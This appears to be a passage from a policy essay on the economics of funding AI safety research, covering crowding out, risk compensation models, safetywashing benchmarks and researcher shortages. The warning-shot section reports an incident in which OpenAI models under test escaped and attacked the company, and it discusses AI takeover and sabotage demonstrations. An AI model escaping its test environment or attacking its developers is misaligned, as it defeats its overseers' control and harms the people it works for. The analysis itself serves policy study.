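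A company would spend only part of the savings on capability research, about half if it divided them the way Gan assumes it divides its computing power. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that a reasonable developer spends more on safety when it has more capability to spare, so some of the money might fund other safety work. The small size of companies' safety budgets is a weaker reason to discount the harm. It might keep the total harm small, but the grant would be small too, so the harm per pound would be the same.

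It is also unclear how much companies would cut their own spending. Small-business grants replaced company spending in one study, while defence research led companies to spend more in another. Neither study was about AI companies. In Tsoy's model, businesses cut their own safety training when their supplier does more, and they might respond the same way to free public training data.

Matching funds could reduce this problem if they covered only increases in a company's spending. Suppose a company spends £10 million a year on safety research. A £2 million grant might let it cut its own spending to £8 million. If the government instead paid half of anything above £10 million, the company would get nothing unless it spent more. However, a company that was going to spend £15 million anyway would collect £2.5 million for no extra work, and any company could relabel ordinary product research as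 safety research.

A government could also require grant recipients to meet a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists that adapt it. In this model, a weak rule can make the final product less safe, but rules for both the builder and the specialists avoid this. Tsoy finds no such effect in a model that includes competition and bargaining between businesses. Until the evidence is better, it would be safer to apply any standard to both builders and specialists.

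### Do small accidents prevent large ones?

Some effective altruists worry that safety research can displace effort even when no company was planning to do the same project. Companies, governments and the public decide how much to do about AI safety partly based on what has gone wrong. If a grant prevents small accidents, these groups may worry less and do less. Unless funders can afford more safety than everyone else would eventually have demanded, their work may only replace effort that others would have made anyway.

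The main example of added risk is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked the company. The immediate damage was limited, and many people called the attack a warning shot.

On this view, preventing warning shots could even do harm, because people need to learn from smaller failures before AI systems are able to take over. After that point, a serious failure may leave nobody able to learn from it. The argument doesn't apply to research that doesn't affect visible accidents, such as methods for verifying treaties.

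Suppose a grant prevents an accident that would do £50 million of damage. If the accident would have had a 2% chance of prompting a law that prevents £10 billion of later damage, losing that chance costs £200 million on average, and the grant does more harm than good. If the chance is below 0.5%, the grant is worthwhile. It would be very hard to tell these cases apart in advance.

There is some evidence that people responded after July. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development of AI capabilities. The leaders of several rival companies supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. The timing fits the warning-sign argument, but AI was also becoming more capable, which could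 have caused the same concern without any accident.

But warnings often achieve little. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, points out that a Citigroup employee warned the bank's executives about risky mortgages in 2007, and that years before the public took much notice, researchers had studied how social media algorithms affect what people read. Fox also expects AI companies to use periods of low public attention to make themselves harder to regulate, for example by becoming important to the economy and the armed forces. A government that waits for an accident before acting may no longer be able to do much.

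The argument also depends on the early accidents being small, which nobody can guarantee. As Booth notes, the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

Much safety research also makes dangers easier to see. If a test shows a model sabotaging a simulated power grid, politicians may take notice without anyone losing electricity. A demonstration is probably less persuasive than a real accident, but it is a far better way to warn people than leaving the public exposed to a preventable accident.

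Funders can preserve most of the warning that accidents provide by requiring recipients to publish near misses and cases where their methods failed. They could also require companies that work with grant recipients to report serious incidents to the government. The warning-sign argument therefore supports disclosure rules, but it is a weak reason to refuse to fund accident prevention.

### How safer technology can raise the risk

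Even if nobody cuts safety spending, companies may use safer technology more recklessly, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to AI in a 2022 working paper. In their model, explained in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, each company chooses how powerful to make its system. More power improves its chance of beating its rivals but makes a disaster more likely. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given power less dangerous, but companies may respond by building more powerful ones.

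In a simplified version, two companies compete for £100 million, and each chooses between a cautious system and a powerful one. A powerful system beats a cautious one 70% of the time, and two systems of the same kind are equally likely to win. If either system causes a disaster, both companies get nothing. The breakthrough makes every system 80% less likely to cause a disaster.

| | Before the breakthrough | After the breakthrough |
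|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cautious system causes a disaster | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a powerful system causes a disaster | 50% | 10% |
| A company's expected gain if both are cautious | £49.0m | £49.8m |
| Its gain if only it builds a powerful system | £34.7m | £62.9m |
| Its gain if only its rival does | £14.9m | £26.9m |
| Its gain if both do | £12.5m | £40.5m |
| What both companies choose | Cautious | Powerful |
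| Total chance of a disaster | 2% | 19% |

Before the breakthrough, each company does better with a cautious system, whatever its rival does, but afterwards each does better with a powerful one. The total risk rises almost tenfold, and both companies end up worse off than they would have been without the breakthrough.

A much larger breakthrough would have helped. If it had cut the danger by more than 98%, the total risk would have fallen below 2% even with two powerful systems.

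The result also depends on the companies holding back at first. If powerful systems had carried only a 10% risk from the start, both companies would have been building them already, and cutting the danger by 80% would have reduced the total risk from 19% to 4%. Modeling Cooperation describes companies in this position as at a performance boundary, where more power costs more than it is worth. Safety research may therefore help most when concern about risk does little to hold companies back.

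Giving companies only two choices exaggerates the effect. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a breakthrough that works at every level of power and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Companies would more plausibly cancel out some or all of the benefit.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is less reassuring. It shows that safety research can raise the risk even when a company has no rivals. The chance of avoiding a disaster in its model is:

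*e*<sup>-*C*/*S*</sup>

Here *C* is how capable the company makes its AI and *S* is the amount of safety research. The company values success at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much it prefers life without AI to a disaster. Its best choice is *C* = *S* - *k*, or zero if *S* - *k* is negative.

If *k* is 1 and *S* rises from 2 to 4, the company raises *C* from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 61% to 47%. But if *C* can't go above 3, because more capability would bring no further benefit, raising *S* to 8 increases the chance to 69%, and raising *S* to 16 increases it to 83%.

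Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be few crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common enough that many people died in crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly.

### Are AI companies holding back?

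One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that AI developers weren't showing any meaningful restraint. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety research can't make them go faster. The essay's author largely agreed that developers weren't holding back at the time, but expected them to do so as AI became more dangerous. The calls for slower development in autumn 2026 suggest that this shift may be starting, although they don't show that developers have actually slowed down.

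Fudenberg and Koh show why safety research might encourage restraint instead. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. When safety knowledge advances faster, companies give up less by staying within the safe limit, because they don't have to slow down as much.

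Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they develop AI at full speed. If safety knowledge advances at half that speed, keeping to the safe limit lowers that growth by 5 percentage points. The companies are jointly better off keeping to the limit only if the disaster risk from racing is equivalent to at least 5% a year. If safety knowledge advances at 80% of full speed, a 2% risk is enough.

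But one company may still race ahead to take the other's customers. In the model, this can happen even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI can. Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new AI systems for longer before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

These models assume that companies weigh risks carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race, varying how risky unsafe development was, and found that falling behind led them to take the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a rival's lead may make them more reckless than a safety breakthrough would. But a game played by individuals is weak evidence of what a company would do.

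*Notes on risk compensation* recommends research that makes moderately capable systems safer, especially systems that companies were going to release anyway, without making it equally attractive to release much more dangerous ones. A government could also give companies early access to publicly funded methods if they accept a limit on capability and disclose what their unreleased models can do.

Free computing power is a riskier kind of support. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide computing power between safety and performance. If stronger systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper computing power lowers safety. For instance, suppose quadrupling the computing power spent on performance doubles performance, and quadrupling the computing power spent on safety research doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster. Suppose also that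 each doubling of performance cuts those odds by 65%. A company that starts with a 10% risk of disaster and quadruples both kinds of spending would raise its risk to about 14%.

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a company that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes everyone less safe. Grants should therefore pay for particular experiments instead of giving companies computing power to use as they like.

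### Safety results that make AI more capable

Some safety research helps companies build more powerful AI directly, as learning from human feedback did. In Gan's main scenario, where racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, reaching the end of the dangerous period one month sooner raises that chance to about 77%. A safety result that also speeds up AI by a month would have to cut the total danger by roughly 6% to offset the added risk. The figure would be lower in a less dangerous scenario, and it leaves out any benefit of getting better AI sooner.

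In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

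| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate science questions, for research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in a game | -50% |
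| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | -67% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks mostly measure capability too. Ren and colleagues warn that companies can use such scores for "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of measuring whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a 20% correlation with accuracy on a language test, and the other had 95.5%. A grant recipient who wanted to show progress could choose the second measure and wait for a better model to improve the score.

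A high correlation shows that capable models score well on a test. It doesn't show that a particular safety method makes models more capable, so these results don't show that safety research speeds up AI. The correlation is better evidence about additionality, because if TruthfulQA scores rise whenever companies build better models, a government has little reason to pay to raise them. The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are far behind today's, so the correlations may have changed.

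Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and funders could make this a condition of grants. Funders could also ask researchers to test the same model before and after applying a safety method, and report the effects on both safety and general ability. This comparison would come closer to measuring the research's own capability spillover.

Avoiding all safety research that also improves capabilities would be a mistake, though. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, because companies are more likely to use them if they sacrifice less by doing so. Suppose one method halves the danger of any model, but only a tenth of developers adopt it because it makes their models slower. Another reduces the danger by 20% and makes models slightly better, and every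 developer adopts it. If all developers are equally dangerous, the first method reduces the total danger by 5% and the second by 20%. The second is better unless the danger from added capability cancels out the difference.

Publication rules could reduce the harm when a result helps capability much more than safety. A funder could let safety teams use such a result without publishing the details, but this would give their companies an advantage and might make the race worse. In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, so a single publicly funded paper wouldn't have this effect. It therefore makes sense to withhold a few results with large capability value and publish the rest by default.

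### Too few researchers

Public money may also raise salaries before it produces much more research. Jensen and colleagues point out that AI developers can respond more easily to a change in the price of computing power than to a change in researchers' wages. A government can rent more computers within days, but training a researcher takes years.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who cost £200,000 each, or £20 million in total, and new grants raise the budget to £30 million. If nobody else can do the work, employers compete for the same 100 people until each costs £300,000, and output stays the same. If a 10% rise in pay attracts about 5% more researchers, the 50% increase in the budget expands the field by only 14%, to about 114 people who cost £262,000 each.

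Larger increases would face the same problem. In 2025 Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, and proposed an international fund that would increase this almost tenfold. If higher pay attracted researchers at the same rate as in the example, ten times the money would employ only about twice as many people. Fox leaves the fund's details for later, including who would do the work.

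The shortage should ease over time. Higher pay attracts students and scientists from other fields, so the same grant may achieve much more after five years than after one. AI agents can also do a growing share of the work, which lets funders buy more research without hiring more people. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and the few dozen grantmakers who allocate most charitable funding would have to assess many more proposals.

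The effect of public funding also depends on where new staff come from. A public laboratory that hires from an AI company's safety team displaces private research even if the company's budget doesn't change. If it hires from a capability team instead, society gets more safety research and perhaps slightly slower progress towards dangerous AI.

Funders could ask applicants where they expect to find staff and prioritize teams that will train newcomers or recruit from other fields. They could also increase budgets gradually and announce them several years ahead. A student is more likely to spend four years on a doctorate in AI safety if there will probably be a job afterward.
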